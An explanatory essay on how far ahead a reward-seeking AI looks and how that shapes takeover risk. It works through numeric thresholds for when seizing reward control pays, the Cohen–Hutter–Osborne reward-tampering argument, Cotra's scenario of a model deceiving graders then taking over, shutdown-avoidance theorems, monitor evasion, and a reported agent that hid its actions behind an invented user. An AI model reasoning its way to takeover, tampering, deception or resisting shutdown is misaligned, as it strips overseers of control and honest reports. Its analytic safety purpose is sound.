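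Selection among whole agents can have a similar effect. Suppose developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. Any agent that can sacrifice an early game to do better in the last one has an advantage, even if the developers call each game an episode.

Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which is close to Carlsmith's incentivized episode but not identical. Under the shared-reward definition, each day in the giving game is a separate episode whichever method the developers use. Under Carlsmith's, that depends on whether the method actually pushes the agent to look beyond the day.

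Carlsmith concedes that the incentivized episode is hard to define precisely. For example, a company might reward a model today for decisions that a skilled overseer expects to be profitable in five years. The reward is immediate, so the episode is short, but the model that scores best may be one that aims at profit in five years. Carlsmith still describes that goal as reaching beyond the episode, because the actual profits never influence the training.

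An episode in any of these senses is a fact about training, and the AI's own horizon need not match it. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded in training for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn to want as many coins as possible within ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time, and both might earn the same reward. Which kind of reward-seeker tends to arise is a separate question. Predicting what a given AI will do depends on the period over which it counts reward, whatever its developers called an episode.

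### Caring about a single action

The momentary hedonist more closely matches what Redwood Research calls a return-on-the-action seeker, an AI that chooses each action to get the highest return on that action and does not care about the return on any other. Redwood Research calls actions "terminal allies" if they unconditionally work towards the same thing. All the actions in an episode are allies in an episode-bounded reward-seeker, while each action in a return-on-the-action seeker is allied only with itself.

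This agent is still not a strict momentary hedonist, because the return on an action includes later rewards. It resembles the followers of Anniceris, who gave each action its own end, a pleasure that could come some time afterwards. A strict momentary hedonist would correspond to an agent with a discount factor of 0. Such an agent would be of little use, because if the only reward comes at the end of a task, it has no reason to do anything useful until the last step.

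With the usual single, undiscounted reward at the end, a return-on-the-action seeker behaves just like an episode-bounded reward-seeker. The two can also agree when rewards arrive along the way. The return has the property that

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

so from the next step onwards, the current action favours exactly what the next action will favour for itself. Each action can leave the rest of the work to its successors without fear that they will pursue something else.

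The two agents differ when training rewards different actions by different standards. Suppose an AI first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and gets a reward of 10 if the program passes. If both actions share that reward, the AI benefits from writing weak tests. Now suppose an overseer also scores the tests as soon as the AI writes them, and this score affects only the training of the test-writing action. If the penalty for weak tests is large enough, a return-on-the-action seeker will write good ones, even though weak tests would have helped the later action get its reward.

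Developers could use this deliberately. Redwood Research discusses MONA, a technique that adds an overseer's approval to the return on each action, so developers can adjust the incentive for each one. If MONA produced a return-on-the-action seeker, developers could set the approval term to zero when using the AI for real work. All its actions would then have the same return, so it would be as useful as an episode-bounded reward-seeker. It might be less dangerous, though, because taking over the world in one action would be nearly impossible.

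Redwood Research finds this only somewhat reassuring, because the actions might cooperate. Each would prefer to let the others risk getting caught, and the actions that ended up controlling the reward would have no selfish reason to share it with the earlier ones. But they would give up almost nothing by sharing, so even a slight regard for the other actions could be enough for a joint attempt.

### Acting on an estimate of later reward

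Many reinforcement learning systems learn to estimate the return they can expect from each situation, and choose whichever action leads to the highest estimate. Such a system may seem focused only on the present because it can act on its current estimates without simulating the future.

The estimate still includes future rewards. Suppose the rewards are the same as in the earlier sequence, 1 now, 0 at the next step and 10 at the step after, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that has been through the sequence many times learns that the last step is worth 10, the middle step 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the first 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. That is the full discounted return, although the agent only ever compared one step with the next. Similarly, a chess program can give up a pawn based on such an estimate without working out how the game will end.

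People may act in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a parent who wants to give a child a good start in life. A hedonist could say that the parent enjoys having this intention now, or that the parent expects it to bring pleasure later. The agent with the estimate combines features of both, since what moves it is present but tracks what will come later. It is like Schlick's person who chooses the outcome whose idea is most pleasant, if experience has made the ideas of good outcomes pleasant.

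Estimates can also be wrong or out of date. In the experiment Garson discusses, the rat went back to the sugar water because it had not yet learned that the drink was now unpleasant. A far-sighted agent with a bad estimate may therefore look short-sighted.

An agent could instead want the estimate itself to be high, like a person who takes a pill to stop worrying about a fire. It would accept a change that raised the estimate without raising the rewards, whereas an agent that only uses the estimate to get reward would recognize that the change made the estimate less accurate.

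Much of a reward-seeker's behaviour may come from learned habits of this kind. Redwood Research notes that an AI can seek return on each action without reasoning explicitly about return each time, because it can reuse most of the reasoning. Limits on computation still make this somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes in one step.

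### One decision, worked through

In this invented example, an AI can cooperate with its developers or try to seize control of its own reward. If it cooperates, it receives a reward of c at each step for T steps, and then the developers retire it and it receives nothing more. If it tries to seize control, it receives nothing for the first k steps, and the attempt then succeeds with probability p. If the attempt succeeds, the AI receives 1 at every step from then on. If it fails, the AI receives nothing. Because c is below 1, the AI receives more reward per step in control than it does by cooperating.

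How likely must success be before seizing control is the better choice? The answer depends on which rewards the AI counts.

An AI that cares only about reward at the current step gets c for cooperating and 0 for seizing control, so it cooperates whatever the value of p, even if an attempt to seize control is certain to succeed.

**Episode-bounded.** Suppose the episode ends when the developers would retire the AI, so that it counts T steps. Cooperating is worth cT. Seizing control is worth p(T − k), because k of the T steps pay nothing. Seizing control is better when p is above

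cT/(T − k)

**Discounted.** The T rewards for cooperating are worth c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹), which equals c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). A reward of 1 at every step forever would be worth 1/(1 − γ) if it started now. It starts k steps late and only with probability p, so it is worth pγᵏ/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears on both sides and cancels, and seizing control is better when p is above

c(1 − γᵀ)/γᵏ

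**Cumulative.** Suppose the AI could go on receiving reward for N steps in all if it took control. Cooperating is still worth cT, because the developers retire it after T steps. Seizing control is worth p(N − k), so it is better when p is above

cT/(N − k)

The table gives the results for T = 1,000, k = 100 and N = 1,000,000. "Never" means that the formula gives a number above 1, or that no value of p would be enough.

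| What the AI counts | Required p when c = 0.5 | Required p when c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | Never | Never |
| Episode (1,000 steps) | 0.556 | Never |
| All steps, discounted by 0.99 | Never | Never |
| All steps, discounted by 0.999 | 0.349 | 0.692 |
| All steps, counted equally (1,000,000) | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

With c = 0.5, an episode-bounded reward-seeker tries only if its chance of success is better than even, but a cumulative one will try with a 1 in 2,000 chance. Both seek only reward, and they face the same choice with the same chances.

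The two discounted agents also differ sharply. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 forever is worth 100 if it starts now but only 36.6 if it starts after 100 steps. Cooperating at c = 0.5 is worth 50, so the AI would cooperate even if success were certain. With a factor of 0.999, the delay reduces the value of control much less. Control is worth about 905 if success is certain, and cooperation is worth about 316. This AI would try for control at a lower chance of success than the episode-bounded one, because it also values reward that comes after the episode ends.

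### The extra life and the better rate

Seizing control offers two benefits in this case. It pays 1 per step instead of c, and it goes on paying after the developers would have retired the AI. For the episode-bounded reward-seeker only the first benefit exists. If success is certain, its gain is

(T − k) − cT = (1 − c)T − k

At c = 0.5 that is 500 − 100 = 400. At c = 0.99 it is 10 − 100 = −90, because a 1 per cent improvement over 1,000 steps cannot make up for 100 steps without reward.

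A longer episode gives the AI more time to make up for the reward it loses during the attempt. At c = 0.99, an attempt that is sure to succeed is worthwhile only if the episode is longer than 10,000 steps. But the required probability of success, cT/(T − k), is always greater than c. So an episode-bounded reward-seeker that already gets 99 per cent of the possible reward will make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent, however long the episode is.

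The cumulative reward-seeker is different because it has 999,000 further steps to gain. Suppose instead that the developers never retire the AI, and it keeps receiving c for as long as it cooperates. The required probability becomes cN/(N − k) for the cumulative agent and c/γᵏ for the discounted ones.

| What the AI counts, with no retirement | Required p when c = 0.5 | Required p when c = 0.99 |
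|---|---|---|
| Episode (1,000 steps) | 0.556 | Never |
| All steps, discounted by 0.99 | Never | Never |
| All steps, discounted by 0.999 | 0.553 | Never |
| All steps, counted equally (1,000,000) | 0.500 | 0.990 |

When the only gain is a higher rate of reward, every agent that looks ahead needs a chance of success above c. The cumulative reward-seeker's threshold rises from 1 in 2,000 to just over 1 in 2. If the plan is still to retire the agent, raising its reward from 0.5 to 0.99 only moves the threshold from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. A promise of continued reward therefore deters this agent much more than a higher reward before retirement, provided that the agent believes the promise.

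The result also depends on whether the AI's want has a limit, and whether that limit applies to each step or to the total. Suppose c = 0.5 and the AI has no use for more than 0.5 reward in any one step, so the better rate is worth nothing to it. An episode-bounded reward-seeker then always cooperates, but a cumulative one still tries to seize control if its chance of success is above about 1 in 1,000, because it wants more steps at 0.5. If instead the AI has no use for more than 500 in total, cooperation already provides everything it wants, so it cooperates even though it counts its whole future.

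### Patience in the formal results

Mathematical results on power-seeking also depend on how heavily agents weigh the future. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) studies agents that act optimally for a given reward function, and examines what they have in common across many reward functions. One result is that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid being shut down permanently, since they can reach no other outcome after that. The paper proves its main results of this type for a discount factor of 1, and extends its results about which actions gain power (roughly, the ability to achieve many different goals) to factors "sufficiently close to 1".

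How close to 1 the factor must be depends on the situation. In the invented case above, with retirement and an attempt sure to succeed, it must be above about 0.993 if c = 0.5 and above about 0.998 if c = 0.99. A factor of 0.99 is too low in both cases, even though it sounds far-sighted.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that how much power an action gains depends on the discount factor. Greedier agents may tend to gather power that is useful in the short term, and far-sighted agents power that is useful in the long term. With a factor of exactly 1, an agent that can stay where it is gains as much power by staying as by any other action, because it doesn't value later reward any less. The cumulative reward-seeker in the invented case is nearly as patient. If its attempt took 10,000 steps to succeed instead of 100, the required probability at c = 0.5 would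 still be about 0.0005.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, connects an agent's patience to what it will give up to avoid shutdown. Thornley argues, for example, that to be at all useful, an agent that wants to discover facts should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. For an agent with a constant discount factor, this requires only a factor above about 0.495. Suppose someone will press a shutdown button after the first step unless the agent spends that step preventing it. If the agent works normally, it discovers 50 facts and shuts down. If it prevents the shutdown, it discovers none at the first step and 101 at the second. It prefers the second outcome, so it will give up 50 facts at the first step to keep the button from being pressed.

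Thornley proves a general version of this, in which more patient agents will give up more. Developers could try to make an AI impatient by rewarding early results more highly than late ones. Thornley considers this promising but notes that impatience also makes agents less useful. An agent with no patience would maximise the result of its next action, ignore everything after it, and seem to a human observer to be "flailing wildly".

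The example of the episode-bounded reward-seeker suggests that this trade-off may be less severe than it looks. The agent is perfectly patient within its task, so it can do long and difficult work, but it does not care about anything afterwards. Thornley's result still applies within the episode, where the agent would give up some reward to prevent a shutdown that would lose it more.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that results like Thornley's need substantial further assumptions before they support claims about catastrophe. For example, survival may help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, and the outcome then depends on how heavily the agent weighs each. An agent may also prefer to stop when someone asks it to. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting it found on a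 walk but drops it when told to.

The invented case leaves out both possibilities, since its AI cares only about reward. Suppose we add a dislike of harming people that subtracts d units of reward whenever the AI tries to seize control. At c = 0.5, an episode-bounded reward-seeker can gain at most 400 from the attempt, so any d above 400 would stop it, even if it were sure to succeed. The cumulative reward-seeker can gain 999,400, so stopping it would take a dislike roughly 2,500 times as strong.

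## Takeover arguments that depend on a long future of reward

A cumulative reward-seeker has far more reward to gain from seizing control than an episode-bounded one, so it will try at lower odds of success. Most published arguments that reward-seeking leads to takeover concern agents with a long future of reward to protect, though this point is rarely discussed at length. The computer scientist Michael Cohen makes it explicit in the abstract of a talk, *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), which starts from the premise that developers train reinforcement learning agents to maximise their long-term reward. Cohen argues that this gives the agents an incentive to secure complete control over their reward, if they can confidently do so, and that complete control requires blocking human control.

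The conclusion depends heavily on the word "long-term". An agent that wants reward only for the next ten minutes needs control only for that long, and people may not interfere in that time anyway.

### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen had already made a fuller version of the argument with Hutter and Osborne in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They consider an agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward.

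The number on the box and the number the camera sees have always matched, so the agent's past observations can't show which one is its reward. The agent can find out by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward jumps to 1, the reward is the number the camera sees, and the agent has learned that it can get the highest reward without improving the world.

The argument needs six assumptions:

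1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. Its way of learning does not strongly favour the hypothesis that its designers hoped for.
4. The experiment that separates the hypotheses is cheap, whichever of them is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
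6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will run the experiment. The fifth makes it likely that some way of taking over the reward channel exists. For example, an agent with an internet connection might set up helpers that nobody notices, one of which might replace the person who enters the reward. The sixth implies that people who try to stop the agent will lose.

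None of the six refers to time, and the experiment requires almost no patience. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.6 per step and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 10 per cent. Holding up the paper for one step has an expected gain of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If the effort reduces its reward by 0.02, even an agent that cares only about that step will try it.

A longer future makes the third assumption easier to satisfy. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1 in 10,000, testing it has an expected gain of 0.00004 over one step, which is not worth the effort. But if a successful test would let the agent keep its reward at 1 for the next million steps, the expected gain is 40. A patient agent will therefore test hypotheses it considers very unlikely.

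This matters for language models, which have read a great deal about what people want before they receive any reward. Such a model might strongly favour the hypothesis that its reward stands for good work, so one could object that the third assumption fails. But it has also read that reward is a number that a program computes, so its reading also supports the hypothesis that its reward is that number. A model could also be certain that the camera determines its reward without wanting the reward, and care about the state of the world, as Turner's rubbish-collecting AI cares about rubbish. The paper's argument is about agents that plan to get whatever their evidence identifies as the reward.

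### Guarding the signal

The argument for takeover starts from a much smaller act, cheating by holding up a sheet of paper. People will notice the paper and take it down. An agent that wants the highest reward at every future step therefore has a reason to stop them, and the surest way is to take away their ability to interfere.

Even then, some risk remains, because a machine might break or people might regroup. More energy and equipment would reduce the risk a little further, so the agent always has some use for them. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the paper, describes people losing a competition for resources such as energy and being left without enough to grow food. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

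How much the agent gains from reducing the remaining risk depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose an agent in control gets a reward of 1 at each step, and has a chance h of losing control for good after each one. If it counts all future steps equally, its expected total is 1/h. With a discount factor γ the total is

1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

and for an episode with N steps left it is

(1 − (1 − h)ᴺ)/h

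The table shows what the agent gains by halving the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

| What the agent counts | Total at h = 0.001 | Total at h = 0.0005 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps, discounted by 0.99 | 91 | 95 | 4 |
| Episode (1,000 steps left) | 632 | 787 | 155 |
| All steps, discounted by 0.9999 | 909 | 1,667 | 758 |
| All steps, counted equally, with no end | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

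For the agent in the last row, each further halving of the risk doubles the total, so it never has enough protection. The agent in the second row can never get more than 1,000, so after the first halving it can gain at most 213 more. The agent in the first row has almost nothing to gain at any stage.

Every agent in the table gains at least something from more protection, and would take more if doing so had no drawbacks. But fighting people for the world's energy takes time, might fail, and might provoke people who would otherwise have done nothing. The agent that discounts by 0.99 would not run even a 5 per cent risk of losing control immediately in order to halve its long-run risk, while the agent that counts all steps equally would run a risk of nearly 50 per cent.

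If the agent plans only briefly, the argument still implies that it will tamper with its reward when tampering is easy. It no longer implies that the agent will disempower humanity, unless it can do that within the time it cares about. Cohen and colleagues accept myopia, meaning short-sightedness about reward, as one of five possible remedies, and discuss their concerns about each. In the 2026 talk, Cohen's main concern was that the remedies appear to unavoidably make a system less capable, which would tempt competing developers to go without them. The loss is clearest for work that takes a long time to show results. An AI with a two-hour horizon can write a program, but a developer who wants an AI to run a company for a year will want it to care about the whole year, which also gives it a year to seize control.

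### Alex and the training game

Cohen and colleagues reason about an abstract agent, while the researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a more concrete scenario. Her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures* imagines a company called Magma that uses human feedback to train a neural network called Alex on a wide variety of difficult tasks. The essay assumes that this method can produce an AI capable of doing advanced science on its own. It also assumes that companies race ahead, and that their safety efforts deal with everyday misbehaviour but are not aimed at the specific danger of an AI that deceives them.

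Cotra first argues that Alex will learn to do whatever gets a high score. The people who grade it sometimes give a higher score to a flattering report than to an accurate one, or miss a flaw that Alex could have pointed out. A model that understands its graders and exploits these mistakes will score better than a model that is always honest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

More recent work applies the same reasoning to automatic checks. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that receive a positive reward for completing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule pays when

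(extra chance of success) × (reward) > (chance of detection) × (penalty)

If breaking the rule adds 30 percentage points to the chance of earning 10, and the monitor catches one violation in ten and imposes a penalty of 20, the expected gain is 3 and the expected penalty is 2. Catching one in five would raise the expected penalty to 4 and make obeying the rule the better choice. But Baum argues that more training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers the chance of detection again. Training aimed at good behaviour may not be enough, because an agent that can recognise such training may learn to follow the rules only during it.

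All of this can happen within a single task, so playing the training game requires no interest in the distant future. In Cotra's second step, Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on research. Progress speeds up, people understand less and less of the copies' work, and eventually they can no longer ensure that misbehaviour earns less reward than behaving well. While people are in control, the threat of a low score keeps Alex's behaviour acceptable. Once Alex can take over quickly enough to stop the engineers from changing its rewards, they cannot punish the actions that led to the takeover, so taking over becomes the action with the highest reward.

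Magma could try to train this out by giving very low scores to any early attempts it catches, but Cotra expects that to teach the model patience. A model that loses reward for clumsy attempts learns to avoid them, but it could still make a careful one later.

Cotra adds that Alex would also have reason to take over if it had developed some other ambitious long-term goal, so the argument covers schemers as well as reward-seekers. A schemer has a long horizon by definition, but Cotra doesn't specify the horizon of a reward-seeking Alex, and the story changes depending on which horizon we assume.

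The takeover story works well if Alex is a cumulative reward-seeker. Alex expects Magma to replace it with a newer model before long, and taking control would let it receive reward for much longer. It would therefore try to take over even if its odds of success were fairly low, though it would prefer to wait for better odds if waiting were safe.

Now suppose that Alex is episode-bounded. A takeover benefits it only if it can change the current episode's score. If the engineers have already recorded that score and used it in training, the takeover comes too late. Otherwise, a takeover can raise the score from whatever Alex would have earned honestly to the maximum. As in the invented case, a model that already earns 0.95 out of 1 should try only if it is more than 95 per cent sure of success. An episode-bounded Alex would need the takeover to be "swift and decisive", as Cotra describes it.

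### Scores that are never final

Developers may not want scores to be final. If a model writes a program that looks good today but turns out a month later to contain a hidden fault, a sensible developer might lower the score and train on the corrected one. This can discourage harm that takes time to show, but it also means an episode-bounded reward-seeker has to look further ahead.

Suppose an AI can do a task honestly and score 0.8, or cheat and score 1. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone eventually discovers the cheating and changes the score to 0, cheating has an expected score of 0.7, so the AI does the task honestly. This retroactive editing deters cheating, but it also makes the AI's reward for today's episode depend on what people decide next month or next year, and so on who controls the records then. A plan to control the company's computers in a year, which would otherwise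 gain nothing for an AI that wants only today's reward, could now raise today's score from 0.8 to 1 and keep it there.

Retroactive editing can therefore give an AI that cares only about one episode's reward a reason to support a takeover long after that episode ends. The motive is no stronger, since the AI still has only one episode's reward to gain. If a failed takeover would leave it with a score of 0, it should join only if the chance of success is above 80 per cent, whereas a cumulative reward-seeker might accept a chance of 1 in 2,000. The AI will also have finished its task by the time the takeover happens, so it has to rely on later copies to go back and raise its score. Those copies have their own scores to think about, but changing everybody's at once would take them almost no effort.

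The AI may accept lower odds of success if it expects other AIs to try to take over whether or not it helps. The winners might give a score of 0 to everyone who refused to help. Suppose the AI's own help makes no difference to the outcome, and the chance that the others succeed is w. Helping is worth w, because the AI gets 1 if they win and 0 if they lose. Refusing is worth 0.8 × (1 − w), because the AI keeps its 0.8 only if they lose. Helping is better whenever w is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44 per cent. Without the threat of a 0 for refusing, the AI would require 80 per cent. Offers of reward from outsiders can put similar pressure on an episode-bounded AI.

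Whether any of this applies depends on which number the AI wants to be high. If it wants a high value for the number that the training algorithm used, editing the log afterwards achieves nothing, because nobody can change which number the algorithm used. Retroactive editing affects this AI only if the developers train on the corrected score. Later events then do influence training, and the incentivized episode, in Carlsmith's sense, becomes longer. An AI that instead wants a high number in the log has a reason to care about the log for as long as it exists.

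Developers could limit the effect by making every score final after a fixed period, such as thirty days. An episode-bounded reward-seeker would then have no interest in anything that happened after that period. However, developers could no longer penalize harm they discovered later.

### Bostrom's reward-maximiser

Nick Bostrom gave an earlier, simpler version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI whose final goal is to maximise the time-discounted integral of its future reward signal, the continuous-time form of the return in reinforcement learning. While its trainers are stronger than it is, the AI gets the most reward by pleasing them. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it gets the most by taking over the reward mechanism and holding the signal at its maximum.

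Bostrom thinks such an AI would still be dangerous, because it also cares about its future signal and will use resources to protect it against every possible interruption. He calls the general pattern "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns much of the reachable universe into equipment that serves its goal and destroys humanity's prospects as a side effect. Cohen and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but also explain how an agent that started out uncertain about its goal could end up pursuing the signal, whereas Bostrom assumes the signal was the goal from the start.

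The discount factor in Bostrom's goal can leave rewards even a day away with almost no weight. An agent that takes one step per second with a factor of 0.99 gives a reward one day away a weight of about 10⁻³⁷⁷, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. This agent would not build defences against tomorrow's threats, let alone against an asteroid. For a reward to keep half its weight after a year, the factor per second would have to be about 0.99999998.

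So Bostrom's AI expands across the universe only if it is extremely patient or can guard the signal without losing reward. The second condition is more plausible than it looks, because an agent whose signal is already at its maximum loses no reward by spending spare effort on defence, so even a tiny benefit makes defence worthwhile. But expansion might put the signal at risk, and an impatient agent has little reason to take that risk for a benefit far in the future. An agent that can only represent future reward as zero has no reason to prefer expanding to doing nothing.

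Bostrom also doubts that a modest goal would make an AI safe. An AI that wants exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made a million, so it may go on counting and checking forever, using more and more resources. The same could be true of a reward-seeker that wants only a certain total. If it wants 500 units and is 99 per cent sure that cooperating will provide them, taking control could still make it surer, but by at most 1 percentage point, and an attempt with less than a 99 per cent chance of success would lower its chance of getting them. A satiable AI might therefore look for safe ways to be more certain, but it would have very little reason to gamble.

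### How the power-seeking theorems depend on patience

A small example shows why the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues need a discount factor close to 1. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and settle in any one of three other states. Each of the four states, including being off, gives a fixed reward at every step from then on, and we choose the four rewards at random between 0 and 1.

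If delay does not matter, being off is the best of the four outcomes in a quarter of cases, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters. The agent does not need to fear death or want power to do this, because staying on gives it more outcomes to choose from.

Now suppose that reaching the other states takes 10 steps with no reward. The agent compares the reward for being off, which starts now, with γ¹⁰ times the best of the other three. On average the best of three random rewards is 3/4, so the share of cases in which the agent avoids shutdown is

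¾ × γ¹⁰

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent avoids shutdown in 68 per cent of cases. This falls to just under half with a factor of 0.96 and 26 per cent with a factor of 0.9. If reaching the other states takes 100 steps, the factor must be above about 0.996 for the agent to avoid shutdown in most cases.

A more patient agent will also give up more to stay on. In Thornley's example of an agent that discovers facts, an agent with a discount factor of γ would give up as many as 101γ facts at the first step, which is about 50 if γ is 0.5 and about 91 if γ is 0.9. Thornley's theorems also cover agents that want their shutdown button pressed. A reward-seeker that expected mostly penalties from then on would want this, and the more patient it was, the more it would give up to be switched off.

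These theorems are less useful for reward-seekers than they may appear. They cover many possible goals, which is why the example chose its rewards at random, but a reward-seeker has one known goal. If it gets no reward while off, and gets some by staying on within the period it cares about, then it prefers to stay on, and theorems about other goals don't make this more certain. An episode-bounded reward-seeker whose score is already final has no preference between staying on and being off.

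### Do the theorems predict what trained systems will do?

The theorems describe optimal policies, which get as much reward as possible in every situation. Training instead produces a policy that did well on the tasks it was given. Turner has warned against using the theorems to predict how trained systems will behave, partly because a reward function shapes an AI but need not become its goal.

One reply, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, proves similar results without assuming optimality. The results apply to any decision-making procedure, even one far from optimal, that a change of settings could redirect towards many different outcomes. If most of the reachable outcomes involve staying on, most settings lead to staying on. But developers select settings that produced good behaviour in training rather than choosing them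 at random, and they can train directly against resisting shutdown.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took this into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received, then consider a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown. Many goals that fit the training rewards would lead to different choices in the new situation, and they prove that, under their assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. The weak point is the assumption that all the consistent goals are roughly equally likely. A system that has learned to stop when people ask it to may well keep doing so in new situations, because that is the simplest way to extend what it learned.

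Another objection is that "power" in the theorems means having options, which is much less than ruling the world. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires and found that they favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open later. Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases that do exist give at most weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. Bostrom and Cohen could reply that an agent with a signal to protect does not have randomly chosen desires, and that its particular desires give it a reason to acquire resources whether or not agents in general have one.

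The objection about optimality also matters less for reward-seekers. Turner's point that a reward function need not become a goal does not apply to an AI that, by definition, wants reward. We can still doubt its ability to plan well enough to carry out a takeover.

The more important objection is that the theorems use a discount factor of 1 for an agent whose future has no end. Language models usually train with the same factor, but it applies only within an episode, so their training does not exactly meet the theorems' condition.

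### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gave a prominent recent warning about takeover in the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. He helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, and he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that September. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began the lectures by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip".

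Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems are pursuing goals and "call the shots", as humans do today, and one person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. A few days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

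*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, reproduces part of what Christiano wrote when he joined OpenAI's board. He wrote that companies train their AI agents to get as much reward as possible, and that it has long seemed possible in theory that this would lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover their tracks. He thinks recent incidents show that this is no longer just theoretical.

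One of those incidents was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. Field (2026) reports Christiano's account of it in *'Sock puppets'*. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent concealed what it had done and invented a user to argue that the code was reasonable. Gibbs (2026) notes in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano also discussed the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Baum describes the hack as an unauthorised cyberattack carried out by an AI model.

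These incidents are good evidence that a capable agent will deceive people and break rules to finish a task, but weaker evidence about the agent's horizon. The agent in the UK test had one challenge to complete, and everything Field describes could have helped it do so. Baum's analysis predicts such violations from a single reward and a single penalty, with no future beyond the task. The incidents also do not show that the agents wanted reward, because an agent that wanted to complete the challenge for its own sake would have behaved the same way.

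"As much reward as possible" could mean in this episode or over all time. Undermining control and covering tracks make sense on either reading. A takeover of the kind Christiano defines is lasting and irreversible. An episode-bounded reward-seeker would have no use for that permanence, although it might bring it about anyway if controlling its score for a few hours required permanently disabling the people who could change it. To predict that an AI would plan a takeover of this kind, we need to assume a cumulative reward-seeker, a very patient discounted one, scores that can still change years later, or an AI with some other long-term goal.

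Christiano's short timetable does reduce how patient an agent must be to attempt a takeover. In the invented case with c = 0.5 and retirement after 1,000 steps, an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would never attempt a takeover that took 2,000 steps. It would need a chance of success above 86 per cent to attempt one that took 1,000 steps, and above 32 per cent to attempt one that took 10. If AI research speeds up as much as Christiano fears, AIs may become able to take over quickly, and then even moderately far-sighted agents would be dangerous.

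Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Better graders would remove much of an episode-bounded reward-seeker's reason to misbehave, because honest work would earn nearly all the available reward. They would help much less with a cumulative reward-seeker, which could earn perfect scores honestly for years and still have a reason to prevent its own retirement.

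## Whether an AI that cares only about the current episode would seize power

An AI that wants reward only for the current episode could still try to seize power if that would raise its reward. Carlsmith accepts this, especially for long episodes, and adds that such an AI may fake good behaviour for the same reason. He still finds it much less frightening than a schemer, and Redwood Research broadly agrees. Both argue mainly that the AI's goals are limited and short-term. The main replies each add a premise, such as a very long episode or a promise of reward from outside, and some of these premises describe a different kind of agent.

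### What a short horizon rules out

Suppose no AI could carry out a takeover for at least six months, and one AI's episodes last a week. Carlsmith points out that this AI has no reason to prepare a takeover or to help with anyone else's. If it found evidence that other AIs were planning one, and could get more reward this week by telling people, it would tell them. A schemer would start preparing now, because it wants what the takeover would eventually bring.

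The AI also wants little. Carlsmith compares an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible across all time and space with one told to make between three and five before five o'clock today. Unless the second AI is arbitrarily powerful, it can easily get more than 99 per cent of what it wants without doing anything destructive. An episode-bounded reward-seeker is more like the second, since it wants a good score on one task, and developers can easily provide that.

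Copies of the AI do not share a goal either. Copies of a schemer that wants paperclips all want the same paperclips, so each gains when another succeeds. A copy of an episode-bounded reward-seeker gains nothing from another copy's high score, and Redwood Research expects that it would inform on the other copy for a reward. Developers could therefore set one copy to watch another. The watcher would be rewarded for spotting misbehaviour, so covering for the other copy would risk its own score for no gain. This works only while developers can recognise an attack that is shown to them. If they cannot, the watcher would have no reason to expect a reward for reporting one.

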